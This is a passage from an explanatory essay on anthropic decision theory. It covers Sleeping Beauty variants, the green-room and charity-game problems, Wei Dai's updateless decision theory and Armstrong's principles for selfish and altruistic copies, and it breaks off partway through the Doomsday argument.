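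Double halfers still face a problem with Beauty's credences at a single moment. Titelbaum adds a second fair coin toss on Tuesday, which has no effect on the experiment. When Beauty wakes, she assigns a probability of 1/2 to heads-and-Monday and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. Her credence that today's coin lands heads is then 1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8, although she knows that today's coin is fair, whichever day it is. Builes grants that this is a serious problem for anyone who became a double halfer to match credences to chances. He thinks that someone who became one because of time-slice rationality can accept the result.

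## One decision for all copies, 2009 to 2017

Philosophers had mostly asked what Beauty should believe when she wakes, and used her bets to test the answer. In 2009, contributors to the web forum LessWrong began to ask instead which policy an agent would want all of its copies to carry out. One problem made the reason for this change especially clear. It came from the forum's founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post called "Outlawing Anthropics". (Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from one's own existence or position in the world.)

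### Green rooms and red rooms

An experimenter looks up a binary digit of π that the agent does not know and treats it as a fair coin, with 1 as heads and 0 as tails. While she sleeps, he copies her until there are twenty of her. On heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. He then asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a deal that gives $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red room. The deal goes through only if all the copies in green rooms say yes. The agent cares about all her copies equally and values every dollar the same.

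On heads the deal is worth 18 − 6 = 12 in total, and on tails it is worth 2 − 54 = −52. Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes in a green room is therefore worth

(1/2 × 12) + (1/2 × −52) = −20,

and she wants her copies to refuse. Then she wakes and sees green. Eighteen of the twenty copies see green on heads but only two on tails, so her credence in heads rises to 90 percent. The deal now seems to be worth

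(0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × −52) = 5.6,

and she accepts, as do all the others in green rooms.

The conflict remains under both SSA and SIA. Twenty observers exist however the coin lands, so both assumptions give a probability of 90 percent when the reference class includes all twenty.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that the agent was counting her copies twice, once in her credence and once in her concern for them. He then found that the conflict remains even if she cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If the deal creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails, its expected value is −1 in advance but (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 3) = 0.6 in a green room. He concluded that an agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure would stop its later copies from updating on evidence of this kind.

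He was uneasy about that conclusion. He thought that if agents are never allowed to learn anything from their own position, they cannot reject the hypothesis that they are Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of disordered matter and last only a moment.

### The same conflict without copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh answered that the problem had nothing to do with copying. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty people can meet beforehand and agree on a strategy. A coin flip selects one of two buckets, one holding eighteen green marbles and two red, the other two green and eighteen red. Each person draws a marble and looks at it in private, and the experimenter offers the deal to those with green marbles. By the ordinary rules of probability, anyone who draws green should be 90 percent confident that most of the marbles were green. The values of −20 and 5.6 stay the same.

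*Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a later post on the forum, has a simpler version with ten people who want to raise money for a charity. An experimenter flips a fair coin and makes one of them a decider on heads, or nine of them deciders on tails. He tells each person only whether they are a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, he donates $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, he donates $700 either way, and if they disagree he donates nothing. Before the flip, a pledge to say yea is worth (1/2 × 1,000) + (1/2 × 100) = $550, so the group should pledge to say nay. But a person who learns that she is a decider should be 90 percent confident of tails, and yea then seems to be worth (0.9 × 1,000) + (0.1 × 100) = $910.

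The post holds that anyone who prefers the advance calculation must also find the mistake in the second one, and that an appeal to consistency does not solve the problem.

The 90 percent credence in tails is correct, and a decider would be right to use it for a private bet at a price that did not depend on what anyone else did. One commenter traced the mistake in the group decision to ignoring the cases in which she is not a decider. She is a decider half of the time, and if the group always says yea, the average donation on those occasions is $910. On the other occasions, heads is 90 percent likely and the average donation is (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.9 × 100) = $190. The policy applies on both kinds of occasion, so its overall average is $550.

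Another way to get the advance answer is to divide each result among the people who bring it about. A decider then values yea at (0.9 × 1,000/9) + (0.1 × 100) = $110 and nay at (0.9 × 700/9) + (0.1 × 700) = $140, so she says nay. Bostrom had suggested something similar in a conversation with Yudkowsky. In the paperclip case, each copy would be 1/18 responsible for the gain on heads and half responsible for the loss on tails, which makes the deal worth 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1. *Correlated decision making* applies the same division to the original deal without updating. Each of the eighteen deciders on heads gets a share of 12/18, and each of the two on tails gets −52/2. The shares add up to 12 − 52 = −40, which is halved to −20 because each set of deciders has a probability of 1/2.

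The division works because eighteen people who must agree make one decision between them. If every copy in a green room had her own deal, eighteen deals would go through on heads and two on tails. The policy of accepting would then be worth (1/2 × 18 × 12) + (1/2 × 2 × −52) = 56 in advance, and the copies would be right to accept. Conitzer's additive games have this structure, which is why a thirder who followed CDT could not choose wrongly in them.

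A decider who follows CDT holds the other deciders' answers fixed. Her expected donations are as follows:

| | Other deciders say yea | Other deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|
| **She says yea** | $910 | $10 |
| **She says nay** | $70 | $700 |

She should do whatever she expects the others to do. If the group has pledged to say nay and she trusts the pledge, she should keep it, but the same is true of a pledge to say yea. She is tempted to break a good pledge when she assumes both that tails is 90 percent likely and that everyone will switch if she does. The copies in green rooms are in the same position, except that they have a much better reason to believe that the others will switch if one of them does.

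### Choosing an output for every place it runs

The updateless approach was slightly older than Yudkowsky's problem. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, published it on 13 August 2009, before it was called updateless decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered an AI's decision procedure, S. Its input, X, is everything the AI remembers and perceives, and its output, Y, is the decision. The physical world is like a larger program that runs S in one or more places. If S returns Y for the input X, it does so everywhere the world runs it with that input. The agent can therefore add up the consequences of a choice in all of those places without asking which place it is in.

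If she is unsure which program the world corresponds to, she gives each candidate a weight. She then chooses the output Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E stands for a possible history of the candidate worlds, P_Y(E) is its probability if S returns Y, and U(E) is how much she values it.

In the green-room problem, the input is a green room and an offer. S runs with this input eighteen times in the heads world and twice in the tails world. If S returns yes, the heads world gains 12 and the tails world loses 52. Each world has weight 1/2, so the expected value of yes is −20 and she refuses. The same method gives an expected value of $550 for yea in the charity game. She also does not need to settle whether she is a Boltzmann brain. If a fleeting brain and a person on Earth would make the same decision, she chooses for both, and nearly all of the decision's effects occur on Earth.

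An agent that never changes the weights of the worlds can still act on what it learns. A commenter on *Another attempt to explain UDT* objected that someone who has seen her cards at blackjack doesn't need to think about the cards she might have drawn in other universes. On Dai's account, she can ignore them. The worlds in which she holds different cards do not run S with the input she has received, so her present output makes no difference there and those worlds add the same amount to the value of every option. Dai illustrated this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. An agent whose score depends on how accurately it predicts each draw will give red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn, as if it had updated.

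The original version had a flaw, because it chose an output for one input at a time. Suppose that two copies wake, one in a blue room and one in a yellow room, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. Each has a different input, so each must guess what S returns in the other room. Dai's later version removes the guesswork, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set it out formally. Before it receives any input, the agent evaluates every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

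EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent implements f. It finds the mapping with the highest value, waits for its input, and returns the output that this mapping assigns to it. One mapping might pair blue with the left button and yellow with the right.

### What an updateless agent gives up

The drawback of this approach is clearest in counterfactual mugging, a case the timeline credits to a March 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. The policy of paying has an expected value of (1/2 × −100) + (1/2 × 10,000) = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays, even though she knows that the coin has landed heads and that paying gains her nothing in this world. In the green room, she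 similarly gives up an expected gain of 5.6.

Yudkowsky's use of a digit of π matters here because the digit is the same in every possible world. When a copy in a green room refuses, she mainly protects the eighteen people who wake in red rooms if the digit is 0, and she is 90 percent sure that those people could not have existed. If a quantum measurement had decided the colours and every branch occurred, both sets of twenty people would exist, and the loss of 20 would be an average over real people.

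The updateless agent also doesn't need a credence about where she is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* suggests that Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and sums this up as "You're all your copies at once." This is advice about how to act. It is still a particular day, and the advice doesn't tell Beauty how confident she should be that it is Monday.

Dai's method also does not always identify the places that share a decision. This is easy with exact copies, but a predictor or a slightly different agent may run another program whose output depends on S only through some mathematical relationship. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" for such relationships and said that how to supply one was an open problem. Newcomb's problem becomes difficult if the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can then calculate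 what the predictor has done, treat the result as settled, and take both boxes. A predictor who foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. A list of five open problems in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* includes this case, and a commenter who returned to the list thirteen years later thought that at least four remained open.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that nobody should choose beliefs to make a decision rule perform well. It holds that SIA, and SSA with the widest possible reference class, have independent support as accounts of what the evidence shows. An agent may have other grounds for rejecting them, but a clash with EDT is not one. Someone who takes this view can accept the deal in the green room and still wish she had bound herself to refuse it. The charity game supports this view on one point, because the decider's 90 percent is correct there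 even though it leads her to say yea.

### Armstrong's case against self-locating probabilities

Armstrong describes his anthropic decision theory (ADT) as the anthropic version of the updateless approach. He started from the argument that probability is the wrong tool for questions about which copy one is, not from computer programs. He then looked for principles that would let Sleeping Beauty choose without using probability in this way.

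Armstrong examines the usual grounds for assigning a probability. One is frequency, which supports 1/2 if Beauty counts experiments and 1/3 if she counts wakings. He finds the same ambiguity in the Bayesian view that probabilities measure states of belief. A well-calibrated forecaster who assigns a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but for Beauty this could mean half of her estimates or half of the experiments. Her answer also depends on the order of her questions. She reaches the halfer's answer if she first asks how likely each world is and then where she is in it, and the thirder's if she starts by asking who she might be.

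Another argument rests on the feeling that some outcomes would surprise us. Armstrong traces this feeling to our sense of personal identity, which evolved because it helps people plan. Someone without it might jump out of a window, believing that somebody else would hit the ground. But our ancestors never experienced duplication or merging, so we have no reason to trust our intuitions about which of two identical people we should expect to be.

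The last ground consists of formal arguments, such as Dutch books and Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from general requirements on degrees of belief. Armstrong points out that these arguments govern how an agent's probabilities must fit together and change, but do not determine their starting values, which is where SSA and SIA differ. Dutch books such as Hitchcock's favour the thirder only under an assumption about how much Beauty's selves value each other's money. Armstrong counts Dutch books' failure to decide between SSA and SIA among the strongest reasons to think that ordinary probability does not suit these problems.

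This last step is open to question. If two credences can lead to the same bets, we can't tell from the bets which one is correct, but one of them may still be correct. Armstrong's argument is also much weaker when the number of observers is fixed. Bostrom's prisoner in the dungeon is uncertain only about his own location, and few people would dispute his credence of 90 percent. Armstrong notes that ADT can be phrased with several assignments of probability, each of which an agent then updates in the normal way. He takes this to show that none of them is fundamental, but it more clearly shows that Beauty can choose a price for her coupon before anyone settles what she should believe.

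Armstrong therefore uses only assumptions that halfers and thirders both accept, and he gives each world the probability an outsider would give it.

### Consistency over time

Armstrong's first principle is anthropic diachronic consistency, or consistency over time. An agent can commit herself to a future decision as long as her future copy remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. If her preferences change predictably, other people can exploit her, for example by selling her something today that she will sell back at a loss tomorrow. To prevent this, she can leave money in escrow, make a public promise, or have herself tied to the mast as Ulysses did. If she has access to her own decision procedure, she can rewrite it. Armstrong adds that she might simply decide she would prefer to be consistent and make the effort to become so.

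The principle is hard to dispute when Beauty actually puts money in escrow on Sunday. It is less obvious when she only would have done so, and Armstrong has to rely on his last suggestion for that case. Whether she resists the principle depends on her beliefs and her decision rule. A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT already want to pay the price that maximises the Sunday total, so the principle changes nothing for them. A halfer who follows CDT does not want to pay it. If the coupon costs 60 cents, she expects to lose 10 cents by buying it now, and she can regard the Sunday plan as a fact about her past that gives her no reason to lose money. The principle requires her to buy anyway, but it does not show that her belief or her decision rule is wrong.

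Defenders of time-slice rationality have another reason to reject it, because they think a person's earlier self has no more authority over her than anyone else does. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise that keeps this style of decision theory's recommendations but treats following them as something like cooperating with one's past self. If this is right, someone who pays the counterfactual mugger honors something like a commitment to her earlier self. A follower of CDT could then admire her for paying without changing his account of rational choice.

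A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a more practical case for the principle. An agent may not want to fix a detailed policy now, because her future self can calculate better. If she expects that self to act against her present wishes after updating, she should make herself updateless and leave the calculations for later. Most agents would then eventually descend from agents that made this change or were built updateless. This prediction about which agents will become common does not give an agent a reason to comply if she never had the chance to change herself and is now in the green room.

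### Adding and averaging

Armstrong applies the principle to the coupon that costs x and pays 1 on tails. The price Beauty's Sunday self would choose depends on her preferences.

Suppose first that her preferences are impersonal, meaning that she values money only because it serves a cause, such as a religion or the value of a company. Both copies give their profits to the cause on tails, so the policy of buying is worth 1 − 3x/2, as it was when Beauty wanted the highest total profit for herself. She therefore wants her copies to buy at any price below 2/3. The copies remember this on Monday and Tuesday and share her goal, so they buy at those prices.

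If she is instead a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, she values the money for what it does for whoever receives it. The calculation does not change, because two people gain 1 − x on tails and she adds their gains together. An altruist who cares about everyone would also care about the bookmaker, whose losses would cancel her gains, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine offer the coupons and assumes that the money she wins or loses does not come from or go to anyone else. The calculation also holds for a less generous Beauty who wants a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, so long as she does not mind which Beauty eats it.

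An average utilitarian divides the total welfare by the number of people. Let Beauty count only her own copies, and treat her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people because they do not remember each other. Each gains 1 − x on tails, so the average gain is 1 − x as well. The policy is worth

(1/2 × (1 − x)) + (1/2 × −x) = 1/2 − x,

and her copies buy only below 1/2.

Beauty pays the thirder's price if she adds her winnings across awakenings and the halfer's price if she averages them, just as a follower of CDT with the corresponding credence would. But two Beauties who pay different prices may agree about the coin and disagree only about what makes an outcome good. Most people who imagine themselves as Beauty would want the most total money by the end of the week. Averaging over two days of her own life is less natural, and Armstrong grants that averaging is more intuitive in the incubator,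 where the copies are separate people.

The green-room deal fits this pattern. A total utilitarian values it at −20 in advance, and an average utilitarian who counts the twenty copies values it at −20/20 = −1, so both refuse. Adding and averaging can lead to different choices in the coupon problem because the coin changes the number of copies. When that number is fixed, they rank policies the same way, just as SSA and SIA give the same credence.

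### Counting other people

Few altruists who average would leave out everyone but their own copies. Suppose that Beauty also counts N other people, whom the coupons do not affect. On heads, she is one of 1 + N people, so buying changes the average by −x/(1 + N). On tails, there are 2 + N people and two of them gain, so buying changes it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + N). She is indifferent when

2(1 − x)/(2 + N) = x/(1 + N),

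which gives

x = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N).

The highest price she will pay rises with the number of people she counts:

| Other people counted | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest price** | 0.500 | 0.571 | 0.647 | 0.664 | just below 2/3 |

If an average utilitarian counts everyone on Earth, the population is so large that each dollar changes the average by almost the same small amount on heads as on tails. The fact that two copies gain on tails then matters nearly as much as it does to a total utilitarian, so the two pay almost exactly the same price.

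Armstrong observes that SSA has a closely analogous problem, since its results in small cases come to resemble those of SIA as the reference class grows. In this example the two problems have the same formula. Let Beauty's reference class contain her own wakings and N other observers. On heads, one of its 1 + N members is a waking of Beauty, and on tails two of its 2 + N members are. Given that she finds herself to be Beauty awake, SSA makes her credence in tails

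(2/(2 + N)) ÷ (2/(2 + N) + 1/(1 + N)) = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N).

If she follows CDT, this is also the most she will pay for the coupon.

The choice of a reference class seems to need a correct answer if it is a question about belief, and there is no agreed way to find one. If it is instead a question about preferences, it depends only on whom Beauty includes when she averages, and she can include more people without changing her mind about the coin.

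Averaging is still a strange way to value outcomes, because the existence of the other N people changes what she is willing to pay for the coupon even though they neither gain nor lose from it. Armstrong acknowledges this as one of the difficulties of average utilitarianism. Someone who rejects SSA because of the reference-class problem might think this is an equally good reason to reject averaging.

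### The incubator and its imaginary ancestor

The incubator problem has no Sunday self to make a commitment, so Armstrong relies on his second principle, irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, if two problems have identical agents who face identical choices with identical consequences and probabilities, the agents should make the same decisions in both, however the situations came about.

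To apply the principle, Armstrong imagines a different history for the incubator's agents, in which the machine starts with an initial Beauty and either copies her or leaves her alone. The people who end up in the rooms have the same options, preferences and chances as before. The initial Beauty can reason like Beauty on Sunday, and her copies must follow her decision under the principle of consistency over time. They buy at prices below 2/3 if they serve a common cause or care about their total welfare, and below 1/2 if they care about their average welfare. By the second principle, agents who never had such an ancestor should make the same decisions.

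Armstrong supports this by imagining a second amnesia potion. Suppose Beauty wakes having also forgotten her whole life before Monday, but keeps her preferences and general knowledge. Someone offers, for a fee, to restore her memories while she decides about the coupon. It seems she should not pay, because nothing in those memories would help her choose, and her Sunday self certainly wouldn't want her to pay.

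A critic can answer that the memories might include a promise. If the reason to follow the Sunday plan is loyalty to a past self, as the commitment reading suggests, it matters whether the agent had a past self. A person who learned that she had promised on Sunday to buy the coupon would have a reason to buy it that the incubator's agents lack. Armstrong cannot reply that the plan is good whether or not anyone made it, because the principle of consistency over time covers only agents who can remember a commitment.

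One can also deny that the two problems have the same probabilities. Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake, but an incubator's agent had no earlier self who could be certain of existing. Someone who thinks her own existence is evidence about the coin may therefore accept 1/2 for Beauty but not for the incubator's agent. Armstrong compares the problems using an outsider's probabilities, which leave out any evidence the agent gets from existing, so the comparison will not persuade anyone who thinks this evidence should affect her choice.

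The imaginary ancestor must also have the same preferences as her copies, which is possible only if the copies agree about which outcomes are better. If each copy wants the money for herself, the two disagree, and Armstrong needs a third principle to determine what they should do.

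## Selfish copies, large populations and the objections, 2011 to 2026

The principles of consistency over time and irrelevant outside details determine what Beauty should pay for her coupon when her copies agree about which outcomes are better, but not when each copy wants the money for herself. For selfish copies, Armstrong adds a third principle, irrelevant inside details. It applies to two problems that have the same setup and allow the same joint decisions, where each agent gets the same utility from each joint decision in both. If all the agents know this, they should make the same choices in both problems. A selfish copy should therefore choose as an altruist with the same payoffs would.

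Two identical copies who receive the same offer will either both buy or both refuse. A follower of CDT will object that the principle ties the other copy's choice to his own, which he disputes. Armstrong answers that even a follower of CDT would want others, including his own future copies, to follow the principle, and that selfish agents can treat it as a deal they would all like kept. This answer is weak, because wanting others to keep a deal is not a reason to keep it oneself. But the weakness matters little in the coupon problem, because a selfish copy neither gains nor loses from the other's purchase.

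### Two ways to be selfish

Even a selfish agent must care about some future version of herself, or she could hardly make decisions. Armstrong found more than one way to define which future versions count as her. He names the incubator's two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the incubator creates one of them, chosen with equal probability, and on tails it creates both.

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. If the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists, she is indifferent to what happens there. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but when there is only one person she cares about that person, whichever of the two it is, because they are psychologically identical. If every copy that exists buys the coupon for x, the gains are as follows:

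| World | Probability | Sum over copies | Average over copies | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, only Beauty** | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| **Heads, only Snow White** | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| **Tails, both** | 1/2 | 2(1 − x) | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

For the physically selfish Beauty, buying is worth

(1/4 × −x) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/2 × (1 − x)) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

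so she pays up to 2/3. For the psychologically selfish Beauty, it is worth

(1/4 × −x) + (1/4 × −x) + (1/2 × (1 − x)) = 1/2 − x,

so she pays up to 1/2. They agree about the coin and about how many people each result creates. They differ only over whether a loss matters to Beauty when it falls on someone exactly like her in a world where she does not exist.

The psychologically selfish agent's column is identical to the average utilitarian's, so the third principle applies directly. The physically selfish agent's expected gain is half the total utilitarian's, and halving every utility does not change a choice. But the two columns match in this way only after she averages over the two heads worlds, not in each world separately, and that averaging goes a little beyond the principle as Armstrong states it.

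The missing factor of two matters when an agent has mixed motives. If an agent weights the total and the average equally, it values the coupon at 3/4 − 5x/4 and pays up to 0.60. If it instead weights physical selfishness and the average equally, it values the coupon at 1/2 − 7x/8 and pays only up to about 0.57.

Armstrong took the two kinds of selfishness from two theories of personal identity, one based on continuity of the body and the other on continuity of the mind. He defined them by the payoffs alone, so that nobody has to settle what makes a person the same person. He thinks we should derive a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences, not the reverse. He also thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

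Psychological selfishness and averaging can recommend different choices when a choice affects who survives. A contributor to LessWrong pointed out that an average utilitarian would feed one copy to alligators if the others gained enough. Suppose each of two copies has a welfare of 10, and killing one would raise the other's to 15. The average among the living would rise from 10 to 15, but a selfish copy who might be either of them would expect only (15 + 0)/2 = 7.5, and so would refuse.

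### Three copies in three worlds

The third principle includes the words "same setup" because of an early objection. The version Armstrong circulated in 2011 required only that the joint decisions and the utilities match. A forum commenter proposed a case with a second coin. If the first coin lands tails, one person exists whatever the second coin does. If the first lands heads, one person exists if the second also lands heads, and nobody exists otherwise. This gives three possible people, each in a different world with a probability of 1/4.

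As in the incubator, one possible person loses x by buying and two gain 1 − x. But an average utilitarian now values the policy at

(1/4 × −x) + (1/2 × (1 − x)) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

and pays up to 2/3 instead of 1/2. The commenter concluded that agents could face the same decisions and payoffs and still pay different prices, so the principle was false as it stood.

Armstrong replied that moving two people into separate worlds matters to anyone who averages within each world, and he revised the principle to require the same worlds with the same number of people in each. The revision removes the counterexample but makes the principle less useful, because it can no longer connect problems that divide the same people differently among worlds. Someone who thinks a selfish agent should care only about her own prospects may also ask why that division should matter to such an agent at all.

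### A gnome's advice

The 2011 version also recognised only one kind of selfishness. Armstrong treated the selfish copy like the average utilitarian and concluded that she should pay no more than 1/2. In 2014, a forum contributor called Beluga argued for 2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Beluga imagined a gnome in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. On tails a human appears in each cell, and on heads in only one. A gnome who sees a human appear should raise his credence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3 by the ordinary rules of evidence, because he existed all along. If he then adopts the human's selfish goals, he will recommend paying up to 2/3, and Beluga saw no reason for the human to ignore this advice.

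The same gnome gives altruists bad advice. If the human wants the greatest total for all humans, the gnome values the coupon at (1/3 × −x) + (2/3 × 2(1 − x)) and recommends paying up to 4/5, but the best advance policy is to pay at most 2/3. Like the decider in the charity game, he makes the mistake of leaving someone out, in this case the gnome in the empty cell, who would also regret the loss to the human in the other cell. Beluga argued that this omission is harmless when the humans are selfish, because a gnome in an empty cell then has nobody to care about.

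Armstrong doubted that one could add gnomes without changing the problem, and asked what would happen if there were fifty gnomes on heads and two on tails. The gnomes would then have a self-locating problem of their own. Under SSA, with all gnomes in the reference class, a gnome who met a human would put tails at 50/51, because only one gnome in fifty would meet a human if the coin landed heads. Under SIA his credence would still be 2/3. Beluga's argument avoids this dispute only because it has two gnomes however the coin lands.

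Armstrong also described selfishness as an equal mixture of concern for the total and hatred, where each copy wants the other to lose. On tails, the hater's gain and the other copy's gain cancel out, so buying is worth −x/2 to her. Averaging this with the total utilitarian's 1 − 3x/2 gives 1/2 − x and a price of 1/2. Beluga answered that the result depends on what the hater wants in a world where only the other copy exists. If she welcomes the other's loss there too, her expected gain from buying is zero at any price. The mixture is then worth 1/2 − 3x/4, and the price is 2/3.

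Beluga also argued the other side. An egoist might pay the counterfactual mugger because both of her possible selves share a past self, but the people the incubator might create share no past. An egoist in the incubator case could therefore deny that the person who might have appeared in her cell would have been her, and decide as an average utilitarian would. Beluga asked whether these were two coherent kinds of egoist. Armstrong conceded during the exchange that one of his calculations seemed to support 2/3, and by 2017 his paper included both kinds of egoist.

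### Agents who are not identical

Beauty's copies decide alike because they are identical. To extend his theory to agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. For example, they might be restricted to making the same decision, or to making opposite ones. A linking is self-confirming if believing in it leads the agents to choices that make it true.

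Lewis's two prisoners illustrate the difference. If both believe they will decide alike, both decline the thousand dollars, and their belief turns out to be true. If both believe they will decide in opposite ways, each expects $1,001,000 from taking the thousand and nothing from declining it, so both take it and their belief turns out to be false.

A follower of ADT looks for self-confirming linkings and adopts them with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises her expected utility, given those linkings and the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong compares this to accepting a mystical brand that forces all its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal reasoner who already exists apart from the others would refuse the brand, but a common ancestor would want all of them to wear it. Armstrong claims only that agents gain in practice by following ADT, not that it is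 the ideal theory of rational choice.

In his example, two Beauties serve a common cause, but each has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing a coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. If both believe that they will decide alike, a Beauty who likes the colour will buy at any price below about 71.7 pence (2/3 of a pound plus 5 pence), while one who doesn't will buy only below about 66.7 pence. Both buy below 66.7 pence and both refuse above 71.7 pence, so the belief is self-confirming at those prices.

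Suppose instead that the coupon costs 70 pence. If each Beauty believes that both will decide alike, one who likes the colour values buying at (1/2 × −65) + (1/2 × 2 × 35) = 2.5 pence and buys. One who doesn't like it values buying at (1/2 × −70) + (1/2 × 2 × 30) = −5 pence and refuses. So if only one of them likes the colour, the belief is false and they cannot rely on it. Without it, the Beauty who likes the colour counts only her own coupon, values it at (1/2 × −65) + (1/2 × 35) = −15 pence, and refuses too. Both then refuse, but only because neither assumed that they would decide alike.

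They may be missing a gain. At 70 pence, a planner who counts the extra 5 pence whenever a copy enjoys the colour would gain from a policy of buying only if the copy likes the colour. On average, this policy produces half a purchase on heads and one on tails, so it is worth (1/2 × 1/2 × −65) + (1/2 × 35) = 1.25 pence to her. An updateless agent who chose a mapping from inputs to outputs could find this policy. Armstrong wanted to extend his result to these prices but left the problem open.

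A more serious gap is that ADT doesn't specify how agents who differ should share their gains. For example, two agents might get 3 and 1 if both press Left, 1 and 3 if both press Right, and nothing if they press different buttons. The belief that both will press Left is self-confirming, and so is the belief that both will press Right. Under ADT, the agents should adopt a self-confirming linking, but the theory doesn't determine which one, and each agent prefers a different one. Armstrong acknowledges that the choice becomes a negotiation, and that his theory is incomplete until someone adds a fair, or at least agreed, way of dividing the gains. He also leaves aside cases in which a linking is likely but not certain. Because of these gaps, the theory gives firm advice mainly to exact copies. The gaps don't affect his results for Beauty, because identical agents who follow the same strategy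 can't expect to gain at each other's expense.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Very large populations test whether the theory removes the paradoxes of self-locating belief or only restates them. Bostrom imagined physicists who have narrowed their theories of the universe down to two, which they consider equally likely. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Just before they run the experiment that would decide between them, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. The case is the best-known objection to SIA. (Armstrong's 2017 paper raises the factor to a trillion trillion, which doesn't affect the reasoning.)

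The additional observers matter only if the philosopher might be one of them. If each universe contains one such philosopher, he is more likely to exist in the larger universe, but any given observer there is less likely to be him. These effects cancel, so SIA leaves the odds even. Armstrong therefore supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains many, N in total. Each philosopher can buy a coupon for x that pays 1 if the larger universe is real.

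An altruist who adds up everyone's gains values the policy of buying at

(1/2 × −x) + (1/2 × N(1 − x)),

so he buys at any price below N/(N + 1). He bets at odds of N to one although he gives the two theories equal probabilities, because if he is right there are N winners and he cares about all of them. Armstrong considers this no more paradoxical than any other case in which a huge benefit outweighs a small probability. The altruist is not counting the winnings of selfish philosophers by mistake, either, since their different aims would lead them to different choices and no linking between them would confirm itself.

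According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because he can win only one prize however many others win theirs. But this is true only of the psychologically selfish kind. Suppose there are N possible philosophers, each equally likely to be the one who exists in the smaller universe. Any one of them has a 1/N chance of existing there and is certain to exist in the larger universe. If he is physically selfish, the coupon is worth

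(1/2 × 1/N × −x) + (1/2 × (1 − x)),

which is positive whenever x is below N/(N + 1). When N is 2, this is the price of 2/3 that Armstrong himself derived for the physically selfish Beauty. When N is a trillion, the philosopher pays almost the full value of the prize. Beluga had noticed that selfish agents who pay 2/3 seem committed to such extreme bets, but didn't think it a strong objection.

The result is awkward for Armstrong's solution. The altruist's bet looked reasonable because a trillion people shared the winnings. The physically selfish philosopher wins one prize at most, yet he stakes nearly that much on an untested theory because he disregards the losses of whoever exists in his place in the smaller universe. The physicists would find him just as presumptuous as the original philosopher.

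One can also accept the philosopher's conclusion. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *SIA > SSA, part 4* that accepting this one counterintuitive result leaves a simple and fairly satisfying theory, whereas rejecting it leads to endless complications.

Armstrong (2021) returned to the case in *Anthropics* and asked what the philosopher knows. Suppose all observers know their birth rank and his is 24,601. Each universe contains exactly one observer with that rank, so SIA gives even odds, and SSA favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one. If instead nobody knows their rank and the larger universe resembles a trillion independent copies of the smaller one, SIA favours the larger universe by a trillion to one, and SSA gives even odds. A follower of either assumption can therefore be presumptuous, depending on what he knows about his place.

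SIA gives no answer when the expected number of observers is infinite. Armstrong argued in 2017 that ADT has an advantage here because it still works if the agents have bounded utilities or finitely many options. Having finitely many options doesn't seem to be enough for an altruist who adds up gains, because any bet that infinitely many copies win would be worth an infinite amount to him.

### The Doomsday argument

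SSA's preference for small populations leads to the Doomsday argument, an early version of which came from the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of surviving some danger. If it survives, 1,000 humans will ever live, and if not, only 100. A woman knows that she is one of the first 100, and she knows her exact place among them. Under SSA, with all humans in her reference class, her chance of having that place is 1/1,000 if humanity survives and 1/100 if it doesn't. Her credence in survival should therefore fall from 1/2 to

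(1/1,000) ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/100) = 1/11.

Under SIA it stays at 1/2, because the larger population made her ten times more likely to exist in the first place.

Armstrong turns this into a choice between two coupons. One pays a pound if humanity survives. The other pays a pound if some independent event occurs, such as a fair coin landing heads, which is just as likely. An average utilitarian divides the pound by the number of humans who ever live. The coupon tied to survival pays only when there are 1,000 of them, so it is worth

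1/2 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005.

The independent coupon may pay in either world and is worth

1/2 × ((1/2 × 1/1,000) + (1/2 × 1/100)) = 0.00275.

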